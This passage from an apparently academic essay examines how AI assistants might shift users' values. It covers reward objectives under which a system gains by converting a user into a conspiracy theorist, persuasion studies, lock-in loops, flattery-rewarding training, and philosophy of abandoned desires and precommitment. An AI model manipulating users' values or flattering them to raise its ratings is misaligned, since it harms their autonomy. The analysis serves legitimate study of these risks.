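Suppose the developer adds up the ratings that Bob gives at the time. Over $H$ steps, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories scores −100 once and 100 at every later step, for a total of $100(H-2)$. Leaving him alone scores $10H$. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best plan is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps, this plan scores 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. By his original values, it would score −1,000.

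One might object that if Bob minds so much, his first rating should be far below −100, to account for all the steps he will spend as a believer. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own ratings, and the two would never settle on final numbers. Adding the ratings also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. Pettigrew's weighted average of past and present utilities needs a similar assumption.

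Carroll and colleagues prove that the result holds beyond Bob's extreme numbers, in any finite case with two sets of values and an irreversible change. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than the best average she would give without it, influencing her is the best plan over a long enough horizon. Suppose Dana is torn between work and free evenings, and gives her assistant an average weekly rating of 6. If she cared only about work, she would be easier to please and would give it a 9. Persuading her takes four irritating weeks, each of which she rates at 2. Her ratings over nine weeks would total 53 with persuasion and 54 without it, but over ten weeks persuasion would raise the total from 60 to 62. A system that plans ten weeks ahead to maximize her ratings would therefore talk her into working more without being asked.

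### Eight choices of whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. The third column gives the best plan for Bob when he starts in his natural state and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | Whose values count at each moment | Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Converted | It pays to make her easier to satisfy |
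| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Converted | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Left alone | Later changes of mind count for nothing, so it can lock her in |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had by then without the system | Left alone | It can't aim to improve on her unaided development, and can still harm her |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at that moment, but her values must develop as they would have without the system | Left alone | It may permit little except doing nothing |
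| Myopic | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | It misses slow harms and can't carry out long plans |
| Privileged | One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to hold; none may rate the system worse than its absence | Left alone | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

ParetoUD also requires that no other qualifying policy be better by one set of values without being worse by another.

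An assistant can change someone by serving his original values. The initial-reward objective looks safe because a system gains nothing by changing ratings it doesn't count, but an assistant following it could push a would-be poet into a life he then hates, a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If Bob starts as a believer, an assistant with the same objective keeps him one. If he somehow loses his belief, the best plan under that objective is to restore it.

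Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. In another example, a news reader enjoys clickbait at first and then loses trust in everything the system recommends. A one-step planner serves the clickbait because the loss of trust comes later, while a planner with a longer horizon can take that loss into account. In Bob's case, the longer horizon causes the harm. Planning two steps ahead happens to avoid the harm in both examples, but Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

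Choosing a forgetting rate is like choosing among these objectives. An assistant that quickly forgets Dana's old values and always serves her current ones acts like one pursuing the real-time objective. If it has helped to change her values, it serves the new ones and no longer gives weight to the old ones, which might have led her to object to the change. An assistant that never updates acts like one pursuing the initial-reward objective. It risks *lock-in*, which means that it keeps serving her earlier values and ignores or prevents later change.

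This is only an analogy, because a Kalman filter doesn't plan and so has no incentive to make Dana more predictable, whatever its gain. The incentive appears when developers train a system to earn high ratings or more clicks over many steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained this way come closest to the real-time objective. They compare the usual training of chatbots on human judgments to the final-reward objective, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. This can reward flattery. The forgetting rate still matters in such systems because it helps determine which values they try to satisfy.

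Lock-in doesn't require planning. The slow assistant had no aim when it moved Dana from 3 to 6.3. Regular updating doesn't always fix lock-in either, because Bob, as a believer, would ask for more conspiracy theories at every update.

### Do conversations with AI change people?

When developers instruct a chatbot to persuade, it usually succeeds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for British policies in text conversations. The AI systems moved listeners' agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for elite competitive debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it, so much of its advantage seems to come from supplying more information. The same study found that AI was more than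 three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behavior.

According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect faded at a steady rate, its half-life was three weeks or a little more. An assistant that talks to Dana every week could renew the effect before it disappears.

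These studies concern opinions about policy. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how wrong various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view of some of the acts. When it argued for a stricter view, average ratings on a nine-point scale rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for a more lenient one, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants hadn't discussed in moral terms stayed about the same.

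The size of these shifts is doubtful. The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. The comparison ratings started near the middle, so they don't show how large this effect would be. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but the sample was small, and only 26 people received the arguments for strictness.

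Ordinary use offers fewer chances to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. Basic income never came up for two fifths of the stealth group, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics.

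Lack of opportunity only partly explains why the effect was so small. If the entire effect came from the three fifths who encountered the topic, they moved by about 0.057 standard deviations on average, only a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. Passing remarks evidently have a much weaker effect than a sustained argument.

The result is reassuring about hidden political campaigns, but less reassuring about Dana's assistant. Basic income comes up only by chance, whereas late calls come up every week because the assistant manages her calendar. The assistant also makes decisions that she lives with, and none of these experiments tested the effect of living with an assistant's decisions.

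An assistant may shift people's priorities without trying to. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers whose own interests conflicted with their obligations to others. Some first discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. In a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of values, those who had a conversation then gave more weight to personal interests, mainly achievement and power, than those who read the list. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had almost disappeared by the end of the next task.

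Such a brief shift hardly matters for Dana's life, but it can distort the assistant's record. If the assistant learns about her mostly from remarks at the end of a conversation, it keeps observing her while she is under the conversation's influence. Random errors average out over many observations, but this error wouldn't if it always overstated her ambition, and a longer memory would only make the assistant more confident in a wrong estimate. The assistant should give more weight to choices that Dana makes away from the chat.

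People can also come to prefer the assistant itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterward, 70 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a person. The effect held even among people who had initially wanted a human. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences away from humans and toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

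This may not be a change in values. Participants also thought more highly of the AI's ability to give emotional support afterward, so they may have wanted good support all along and learned where to find it. If so, an assistant that recorded "prefers talking to AI" as one of Dana's values would be mistaking an effect of its own availability for something she values.

### When people hear their own views back

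*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which an AI learns what its users believe and repeats it to them, and the users take the repetition as independent confirmation. Suppose Dana mentions that she probably puts work first. A month later the assistant tells her that she has always put work first, and she becomes surer of it because she counts her own remark a second time. If she then repeats it with more confidence, the assistant treats that as further evidence that she puts work first.

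In their mathematical model, one AI and its users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and everyone keeps receiving new, noisy observations. Let $N$ be the number of users plus one for the AI, $\lambda_1$ the AI's trust in each user's stated belief, and $\lambda_2$ each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group settles on a false answer with certainty if

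$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Each pass through the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by the left-hand side. When the left-hand side is above 1, it works like a forgetting factor greater than 1, so old evidence gains weight as it ages and new observations can't match it.

With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough for the loop to run away. For Dana and a private assistant, $N-1$ is 1. If the assistant fully trusts what she says, the loop runs away only if she trusts its account of her more than her own experience. That seems unlikely for late calls, but less so for a question she has never thought about. The correct answer is also fixed in the model, while what Dana values may change as she discusses it.

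Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model. Each consulted an authority without knowing that it only summarized the group's own opinions. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. This shows the loop can work in ordinary language, but simulated people may defer to an authority more readily than real people do.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is weaker. They analyzed a year of conversations from about 167,000 people who used ChatGPT models through another site. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when new versions of the models arrived, which is consistent with the hypothesis. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures showed a decline, but only two were statistically significant.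 They say they are unsure why the drops occurred. A narrower range of ideas in messages also doesn't show that any one user's values had become harder to change.

### Influence that people want

People often welcome influence on their values. A student hopes that a good teacher will change what she finds interesting, and many people enter therapy to stop caring so much about something. If Dana asked her assistant to help her worry less about work, a change in her values would be a sign of success.

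Carroll and colleagues show why no formula based only on ratings can separate such cases from Bob's. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's ratings are identical, so an objective based only on them must either convert Bob or leave Diana on the couch. Most people would want to protect Bob, and many would want the trainer to nudge Diana, particularly if she had hired it for that purpose. The cases differ in ways the ratings don't capture, such as who asked for the influence and whether it works by giving reasons.

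A ban on influence would therefore rule out some of the best uses of an assistant, and it would be hard to define. Carroll and colleagues count a change in someone's values as influence if those values would have developed differently had the system done nothing. For an assistant that Dana uses every day, "nothing" could mean silence, a neutral answer or no assistant at all, and each gives a different baseline. Nor would her values necessarily have developed better without the assistant, since she might have worked herself into exhaustion.

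The comparison is still useful for groups of users. A company could, for example, randomly assign some users an assistant that accepts late calls by default and others one that asks each time, then survey both groups about their values. Velez and colleagues' experiment shows that this is practical. It had 2,566 people in the final comparison and a margin of error of about 0.035 standard deviations, so a study of that size could detect an influence too weak for any individual to notice.

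The method doesn't work for one person. If the assistant alternated between two ways of behaving and compared Dana's scores, it would need about 116 observations to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations against the noise of typical survey answers. At one clash a week, that would take more than two years. Any lasting influence would also carry over from one period to the next, making the effects of the two behaviors harder to distinguish.

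An assistant can take some simpler steps for an individual. It can record how each piece of evidence arose, so that it gives less weight to a call Dana merely let stand than to one she chose. It can sometimes offer her options that don't fit her profile, to test whether the profile is still right. And it can keep her earlier statements, with dates, so that she can look back at them if she wonders how she ended up working every evening.

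Asking for her consent is a stronger safeguard. Before starting a program meant to change how she feels about work, the assistant could ask whether she wants it, and some months later ask whether she is glad of it. This is a modest version of ParetoUD that consults only two of her possible selves. Her first answer is more informative, because she would also be glad afterward if the assistant had successfully manipulated her. But a rule requiring advance consent couldn't cover changes that neither she nor the assistant foresaw, such as a gradual shift toward work because the assistant made late calls easy to take.

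## Whether abandoned values still count

From age 20 to 40, Dana wanted above all to run her own firm. She took evening courses in accounting and skipped holidays to save for it. She recently lost interest, though nobody talked her out of it. Now a retiring colleague offers her his firm. Her assistant knows that she no longer wants one, so her old wish is not evidence of what she wants now. The wish may still count in its own right. If it does, the assistant has some reason, perhaps a small one, to recommend accepting.

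### The case for ignoring them

Many philosophers would give no weight to a wish that a person has abandoned. R. M. Hare imagined that he had wanted to drive trains as a small boy, and that he was unexpectedly offered a job as an engine driver when he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. He asked whether his boyhood ambition should count in the decision, and most people would say no.

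Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide by what one wanted ten years ago. He had once held that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, but changing desires convinced him that no version of this theory could work. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, illustrates the difficulty with a man who has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party, his tastes change for good and he wants easy listening instead. If every desire counts, his decades of wanting rock and roll seem to outweigh one week of wanting easy listening, and his friends should make him listen to music he no longer wants.

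One reply is that his old desire has lapsed. Parfit (1984) observes in *Reasons and Persons* that some desires are implicitly conditional on our still having them. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want this only if I still feel like it then. Parfit thinks this holds for many of the desires we expect to enjoy fulfilling. The birthday wish is probably one of them, so the friends who play easy listening aren't overriding anything.

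Other desires don't depend on our continuing to have them. Parfit describes meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions, and strongly wanting her to succeed. He knows the feeling won't last, but he wants her to succeed even after he stops caring. His hardest example comes from his own life. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he most wanted to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. As an older man he had no desire to write poems, though he thought poetry as worthwhile as ever. He says most of us would find it hard to believe that his old desire gave him a strong reason to write some.

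Parfit thinks it matters how a person lost the desire. If Dana now thinks that running a firm is an empty ambition, she can reasonably ignore her old wish, because it depended on a judgment she rejects. She might instead fear that she has grown lazy and that her younger self judged better. Parfit points out that she would then still believe what she used to believe and merely care less about it. In both cases, whether the old wish counts depends on her present judgment. If her interest moved elsewhere, as his did, she can't dismiss the wish by rejecting the judgment behind it. A person's old wishes therefore have the best claim on her when they are for things she still considers worthwhile.

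A record of why a user's preference changed can help an assistant judge whether the old preference should still count. Few records would show whether the old preference was conditional, but an assistant could ask when the user first states it.

### If future wishes count, why not past ones?

It seems imprudent to ignore what you will want at 70 just because you don't want it at 40. A common explanation is *temporal neutrality*, the idea that a desire's importance doesn't depend on when you have it. But this implies that past desires should count too.

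Parfit uses this point against the theory that each person has most reason to do what is best for herself over her whole life. If fulfilling her desires is what is best for her, a defender of the theory must either accept that the former would-be poet has a strong reason to write poems, which is hard to believe, or say that past desires don't count because they are past. In the second case, he has to explain why people must give full weight to future desires, which aren't present either.

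Counting past desires equally has even stranger results when they lasted a long time. Parfit imagines that for fifty years he works to save Venice and pays regularly into a fund for the city. Then, with only a few years left to live, he finds a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If both the strength and the duration of a desire matter, his two old desires, that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviors, may outweigh all his future desires. Canceling the payments would then be irrational, although he will never again want to make them. On this view, an assistant that managed his accounts would have to advise him to keep paying.

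Heathwood describes a solution that counts a desire as satisfied only if the person wants something and gets it at the same time. Under this rule, the birthday guest gets easy listening. The rule also avoids the opposite mistake of looking only at what someone wants today. A person who will want to play pushpin, a trivial game, until tomorrow and then to read poetry for the rest of her life is better off with a permanent supply of poetry. Dana's pension will matter because she will want the money when she receives it, but her wish for a firm doesn't count because it ended before she could own one. The rule applies equally at every age, so it can explain why future desires count and abandoned ones don't without treating the past as special.

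Heathwood prefers a variant in which what matters is believing that you are getting what you want. On that theory too, past desires have no direct effect on how well a person's life is going. But he says we shouldn't ignore them, because they are often decent indicators of what the person wants now or will want later.

Other philosophers deny that a person must hold a desire at the time it is fulfilled for it to count. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues that satisfying a desire someone no longer holds affects her well-being. According to *Prudence and past selves* (2018), people can benefit their past selves in at least two ways, which traditional accounts of prudence can't easily accommodate. A talk published by the University of Oxford, *Past desires and well being*, argues the opposite, that people who think well-being consists in fulfilled desires should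 not count abandoned desires, even unconditional ones.

Even if Bruckner is right, the consequences for Dana are limited. Accepting the firm might make her twenties and thirties go better, in that her efforts then would have led to what she wanted. But she would still have to run the firm for years without wanting to, and it isn't obvious that she must do this to improve a part of her life that is over.

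### Wishes about what happens after death

Most people think we should respect a dead person's wishes about her funeral or letters. These desires can't be conditional on her still having them when they are fulfilled, at least if she expects death to be the end of her. In a version of the Venice example, Parfit works for the city all his life and still cares about it when he dies, but a flood later destroys it, so his life's work was in vain. Parfit thinks one can defend either claiming or denying that his life went less well as a result.

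The wishes of the dead seem to cause trouble for anyone who dismisses abandoned desires. If a desire gives no reason once nobody holds it, and the dead hold no desires, then it shouldn't matter whether we carry out their wishes. In *Past desires and the dead*, Luper (2005) suspects that many readers, including Mark Vorobej (1998), think Parfit is committed to an argument like this. Luper replies that the argument rests on a subtle equivocation and doesn't commit Parfit to indifference about what happens after death. But Luper also doubts Parfit's case for dismissing the abandoned desires of the living.

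The phrase "no longer cares" covers two different situations. Dana no longer cares about owning a firm because she now wants other things. A dead woman no longer cares about her funeral because she no longer exists, and she never took her wish back. Parfit's question also concerns what someone should do about her own former desires, while the question about a dead person's wishes is what other people should do. One can therefore advise Dana to decline the firm and still carry out her grandmother's will.

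This separates the dead from people who have changed their minds, but it doesn't fully separate them from the former poet, as Parfit himself objects. A defender of self-interest might say that we can ignore desires lost through a change of mind, while the dying never changed theirs. But this reply doesn't cover the many desires that people lose without deciding they were mistaken.

In *What We Owe Past Selves*, Munch starts from the idea that we should respect the privacy of dead people and argues that we sometimes ought to respect the privacy of our own past selves. An assistant that keeps years of conversations holds many things the user said in confidence when younger. If Munch is right, the user's willingness to share them now may not settle whether the assistant should.

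### The sister who changed her mind

The dispute is also a problem for preference utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. They need to say which preferences count. Bykvist (2003) devoted a chapter to the question, *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences*. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, considers the possible answers and finds none satisfactory.

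A preference that a person had in the past about what should happen now can still be satisfied, because satisfying a preference just means bringing about what the person preferred. For example, someone may want to give money to Oxfam next year even if he has become too selfish by then to want to. Giving the money next year would satisfy that preference, no matter when he formed it.

A utilitarian could decide never to count abandoned preferences. One justification would be that only the pleasure of getting what we want has value, and satisfying an abandoned preference brings no pleasure. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks this justification excludes too many preferences. He wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever finds out that they are, and many of our most stable preferences are like this.

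However, if the utilitarian counts all satisfied preferences by their strength, a past preference can outweigh a present one. Rønnow-Rasmussen's example is Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale. She now has some interest in selling, but this preference is weaker than her old one. If only strength matters, Tom should keep the house, even though his sister no longer wants him to. A more extreme case is a choice between a world of people whose preferences about their experiences are satisfied and an empty world that contains everything its dead inhabitants wanted. If the dead wanted it strongly enough, the theory implies that we should choose the empty world.

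The obvious compromise is to count past preferences at a discount, or only when they don't compete with present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that nothing justifies the discount. Parfit's conditional desires don't, since they only reduce the number of difficult cases. Rønnow-Rasmussen also doubts that many people's desires have such a complicated condition attached. He suggests that the old desire may often still be there, only weaker than the new one. Against the rule about competition, he follows the philosopher G. E. Moore in holding that something valuable in itself has the same value in every situation. Satisfying a past preference therefore can't lose its value because a competing preference has appeared. He concludes that preference utilitarianism has a serious problem, though he thinks that ignoring past preferences perhaps fits our intuitions best.

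His suggestion that the old desire may survive in a weaker form is useful for an assistant. If Dana still has a little of her ambition, the assistant should include it in its estimate of her present values. The objection to discounts matters less here because an assistant only needs a sensible rule for advising Dana, not the theory of what is valuable in itself that a preference utilitarian needs.

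Much like the assistant, Tom has no preference of his own and has to act on behalf of someone who has changed. Rønnow-Rasmussen notes that Tom may feel refusing to sell would be paternalistic, but sets this aside to concentrate on the value of satisfying the preferences. For an assistant, avoiding paternalism is among the strongest reasons to follow the present wish.

### Deciding for a collection of selves

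Pettigrew treats a person as a collective whose members are her past, present and future selves. Whoever is present decides on behalf of all of them. With the weights held fixed across possible outcomes, his rule is to choose the act $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s) \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(a, s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability that the present self gives to the state of the world $s$, and $U_i(a,s)$ is how much the self at time $i$ values the result of act $a$ in that state. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Pettigrew averages the utilities over time but uses only the present self's probabilities, because we normally assume that a person's current beliefs already take into account what her earlier selves knew. He doesn't make that assumption about values. New evidence can't show that Dana was wrong to want a firm the way it can show that she was wrong about a client's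 budget.

In the offer from Dana's colleague, say that her past self rates accepting at 10 and declining at 0, while her present self rates accepting at 2 and declining at 6. With a weight of $w$ on the past self and $1-w$ on the present one, the two options score

$$\text{accept} = 10w + 2(1-w) = 2+8w, \qquad \text{decline} = 6(1-w) = 6-6w$$

Accepting wins when $14w$ exceeds 4, so $w$ must be above $2/7$, or about 0.29. In general, the past wins if its share of the weight exceeds

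$$\frac{d_{\text{now}}}{d_{\text{now}}+d_{\text{past}}}$$

where each $d$ is the margin by which that self prefers its favorite. The margins here are 4 and 10. If the younger Dana had used larger numbers for the same feelings and rated the firm at 20, the threshold would drop to about 0.17, and nobody can go back and ask her how strongly she felt.

Equal weights for every year of life would favor the firm. If Dana has 40 years ahead of her and keeps her present values, her 20 years of ambition get a third of the weight, so accepting scores 4.7 and declining 4. A little more than 16 years of ambition would be enough to outweigh 40 years of not wanting a firm.

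Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly restricts how much weight a person gives to each of her past, present and future selves. He rejects a requirement of equal weights because they could leave her feeling alienated from her own decisions. He offers considerations she might use to set the weights, most of which concern how closely two selves are connected. For example, they may share memories, beliefs or values, or one may have benefited from the other's sacrifices.

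### What a person might owe her earlier selves

Pettigrew argues against the claim that past values must always get zero weight. To refute it, he needs only one case in which giving them some weight is reasonable.

Pettigrew rejects a popular example meant to suggest that past values count. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest, but many people feel that he shouldn't send for one. Brandt's response was that Bill's new desire isn't "ideal" and we can ignore it. Pettigrew replies that if Brandt ignores both the past values and the new ones, nothing is left to guide Bill. He thinks Bill still holds his old values and terror is interfering with his ability to act on them. He compares Bill with Brenda, who converts after days of standing before Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured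 on the way home. Few people would object to her asking for a priest, because her values have really changed.

On this reading, Bill's request is poor evidence of what he values now, and his lifelong record is better evidence. The same may be true in many cases where it seems right to follow someone's earlier values. If Dana messages an assistant at three in the morning asking it to resign from her job for her, we don't have to give her past values any authority to think the assistant should hesitate.

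Pettigrew's positive argument begins with two examples. Roshni's late grandmother worked long hours in hard jobs to pay for her daughter's schooling, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni. Roshni knows her grandmother wanted her to go to university, though her grandmother never said so. Roshni herself leans slightly against going, but if she went because of her grandmother's wish, we would think her reason sound. Blandine, the would-be musician who turned to physics, is in a similar position. Her younger selves stayed in to study and practice while their friends went out, and without that work she wouldn't have a place to study physics. Pettigrew concludes that she may give their love of music some weight.

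Unlike Roshni's grandmother, who died holding her values, Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew answers that the younger Blandine, regarded as a separate self, never gave up her values but went out of existence still holding them, as the grandmother did. But people usually change gradually, so there may be no moment at which one Dana ended and another began. If she is a single person throughout, she can withdraw her old wish in a way that nobody can withdraw the grandmother's.

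Whether abandoned values count also depends on what values are. Someone who thinks that our values are estimates of what is objectively good can treat Blandine's old values like her old beliefs. On this view, Blandine has already taken them into account in forming her new ones, so they deserve no further weight. The grandmother's opinion, however, might still teach Roshni something. Pettigrew rejects this view, arguing that it can't explain why the grandmother's sacrifices matter, since her opinion would be equally good evidence if she had made none.

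He goes further and argues that a person is sometimes obliged to give weight to her past selves' preferences. His Beneficiary Principle says that someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices must give some weight to the preferences of whoever made them. It resembles John Rawls's principle of fairness, which supports taxing people who benefit from public services that others pay for. The obligation is stronger if the sacrifice was large, and weaker if the beneficiary couldn't have refused the benefit. If the benefit was unjust, the principle creates no obligation.

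The principle has to exclude people who do favors to put others in their debt. Pettigrew therefore counts an act as a sacrifice only if the person didn't expect compensation and wouldn't have received any if their intentions had succeeded. The grandmother made a sacrifice if she taught Roshni so that Roshni could go to university if she chose, but an investment if she taught her so that she would go.

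This condition greatly weakens the argument for ambitious past selves. If Dana saved for twenty years to own a firm, she was investing in her own project, and under the principle her present self owes her younger self nothing. If she saved to be free to choose at 40, the principle applies, but declining the firm is one way to use that freedom. The younger Dana may still have preferred the firm, and Pettigrew would give that preference some weight, but it is a weak basis for obliging the older Dana to take on years of unwanted work.

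Robert Nozick objected more generally to principles like this one, arguing that nobody may throw a book into your house and then demand payment, even if you enjoy the book. Pettigrew replies in part that we can have obligations that nobody is entitled to enforce. He also gives an example that doesn't depend on benefits, in which the members of a trapped group take turns making decisions, one at a time. He says each should consider the others when her turn comes, just as the present self should consider selves who can't decide now. One could answer that Dana's earlier selves have already had their turns and won't have to live with the result.

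### Why the weight is not a forgetting factor

Weight given to a past self can affect a decision through the same arithmetic as weight given to old evidence. In the firm example, the assistant might give Dana's past values no authority but be unsure whether she has really changed. If she still has her old values with probability $p$, accepting is worth $10p+2(1-p)$ to her and declining is worth $6(1-p)$. Accepting is better if $p$ is above $2/7$, the same threshold as before.

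When the assistant is unsure and the past also has some authority, the total weight on the old ratings is

$$w + (1-w)\,p$$

The table compares three values of $w$. Before asking Dana, the assistant thinks there is a 40 percent chance that she still wants a firm. She then says clearly that she doesn't, and the probability falls to 2 percent.

| Authority of the past, $w$ | Total weight before asking | Advice | Total weight after asking | Advice |
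|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | Accept | 0.02 | Decline |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | Accept | 0.12 | Decline |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | Accept | 0.31 | Accept |

All three assistants give the same advice before Dana answers the question, and her answer changes the advice of two of them. With $w$ at 0.3, no answer about what she wants now could change the advice, because the total stays above $2/7$ even if the assistant is certain that she has changed.

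Both weights tend to shrink over time. Old evidence counts for less because Dana has had time to change, while Pettigrew's weight can fall because Dana shares fewer memories, beliefs and values with a more distant past self. When her choices are noisy, the assistant should look further back to estimate what she values now, but noise is no reason to give an abandoned value more authority. If Dana discovered that her younger self had given up far more for her than she had realized, that self's claim might grow, though the assistant would learn nothing new about what she wants now.

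A developer therefore can't give past values authority by choosing a slower rate of forgetting. That would make the assistant worse at noticing what Dana wants today, and its estimate would mix her old and new values in proportions that depend on how often she revealed them. The assistant would also lose track of the old values. If a fading average of her ambition has dropped from 9 to 3, the assistant can't tell from the 3 that it was ever 9. To take the younger Dana into account, it would need a dated record of what she wanted, kept separate from its estimate of what she wants now.

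### What an assistant should do with an abandoned wish

The views lead to different advice when Dana has said, calmly and clearly, that she no longer wants a firm.

| View | Weight on the old wish | Advice about the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt, and the rule that desire and fulfillment must coincide | None | Decline |
| Equal weight for every year of her life | One third | Accept |
| Parfit | None if the wish was conditional or she now rejects the ideal behind it; otherwise, a strong reason to act on it is hard to believe | Decline |
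| Rønnow-Rasmussen | No answer is satisfactory, but none at all fits intuition best | Probably decline |
| Pettigrew | The weight Dana chooses, perhaps with a minimum that she owes | Accept if the weight is above 0.29 |

Equal weighting is the only view on which the assistant should recommend the firm regardless of what Dana thinks of her former ambition, and its results in the Venice case are hard to accept. Pettigrew's view allows past values to count, but the present self sets their weight. If Dana has considered her younger self's hopes and still says no to the firm, she has already set that weight. An assistant that added its own would replace her judgment about how much her past should matter, and might count the past twice.

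Even if Dana owes her younger self something, the assistant isn't entitled to enforce that obligation. Pettigrew's reply to Nozick relied on the difference between having an obligation and having someone enforce it. An assistant that quietly accepted late calls because Dana would have wanted them last year would be enforcing her past self's claims against the person it works for. It should not give her abandoned values any authority on its own initiative.

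The assistant can still give her the chance to consider the values she has abandoned. For a decision as large as the one about the firm, it might mention once that she wanted this for twenty years and ask whether that still matters to her. She may have forgotten how much she gave up for it, or may feel relieved to say that it no longer matters. Repeating the reminder would pressure her. A routine call on a Thursday evening doesn't warrant a reminder.

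An old value can also break a tie. If Dana has money to give away and doesn't mind which of two charities gets it, the assistant could suggest the one she supported for years. Because she now rates them equally, any positive weight on her past values decides between them, and following it doesn't conflict with anything she now wants. Rønnow-Rasmussen objected to such a rule on the grounds that the value of satisfying a past preference can't depend on whether a present one competes with it. The assistant can make the suggestion without settling that question, since Dana can turn it down.

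## When an earlier choice may bind a later self

People sometimes make a *precommitment*, an instruction meant to hold against their own later wishes. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to disregard this precommitment and help her order fast food. Dana, by contrast, never asked anyone to make her buy a firm even if she lost interest in it.

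Nobody can use an assistant to precommit if it always follows the latest instruction, but treating the first instruction as final would prevent Alice from ever changing her mind. Most memory systems would follow the latest instruction by default, because they would process the fast-food order as an ordinary update to an old preference.

The question is partly one of evidence. Alice gave the instruction because she expected to be tempted, so a request for fast food is roughly what she predicted. Suppose she would ask on 30 percent of evenings if she were only tempted, and on 60 percent if she had given up the diet for good. One request then doubles the odds that she has given it up, which raises the probability from, say, 5 percent to about 10 percent.

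But even if the assistant knew for certain that Alice wanted a burger tonight more than anything else, it would still have to decide whether her earlier instruction has authority over that wish, since she gave the instruction for exactly this situation.

### Five minutes or thirty

Pettigrew analyzes temptation with an example. At one o'clock, someone who has worked all morning wants to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he logs on, he will want to stay for thirty minutes.

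| Time | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00, before logging on | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |
| 1:05, if he has logged on | Thirty minutes | Five minutes | None |
| 1:31, afterward | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |

If he does what he most wants at each moment, he logs on at 1:00, stays on at 1:05, and ends up with the outcome he ranks last both before and after. Pettigrew sets out five ways to deal with this.

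*Sophisticated choice* means predicting one's later choices and planning around them. Suppose someone wants to spend five minutes online but foresees that he will spend thirty minutes if he logs on, so he doesn't log on. He avoids the worst outcome but misses the five minutes he wanted.

*Binding* removes the later choice. At 12:59 someone installs an app that will log him off after five minutes, which makes sense if the app costs him less than the break is worth. Alice's instruction works the same way. But binding takes an option away from someone who will want it, and many philosophers think that removing people's options reduces their autonomy. Pettigrew points out that the effect may depend on whether autonomy belongs to each temporary self or to the whole person. If it belongs to the whole person, someone who installs the app is still running his own life.

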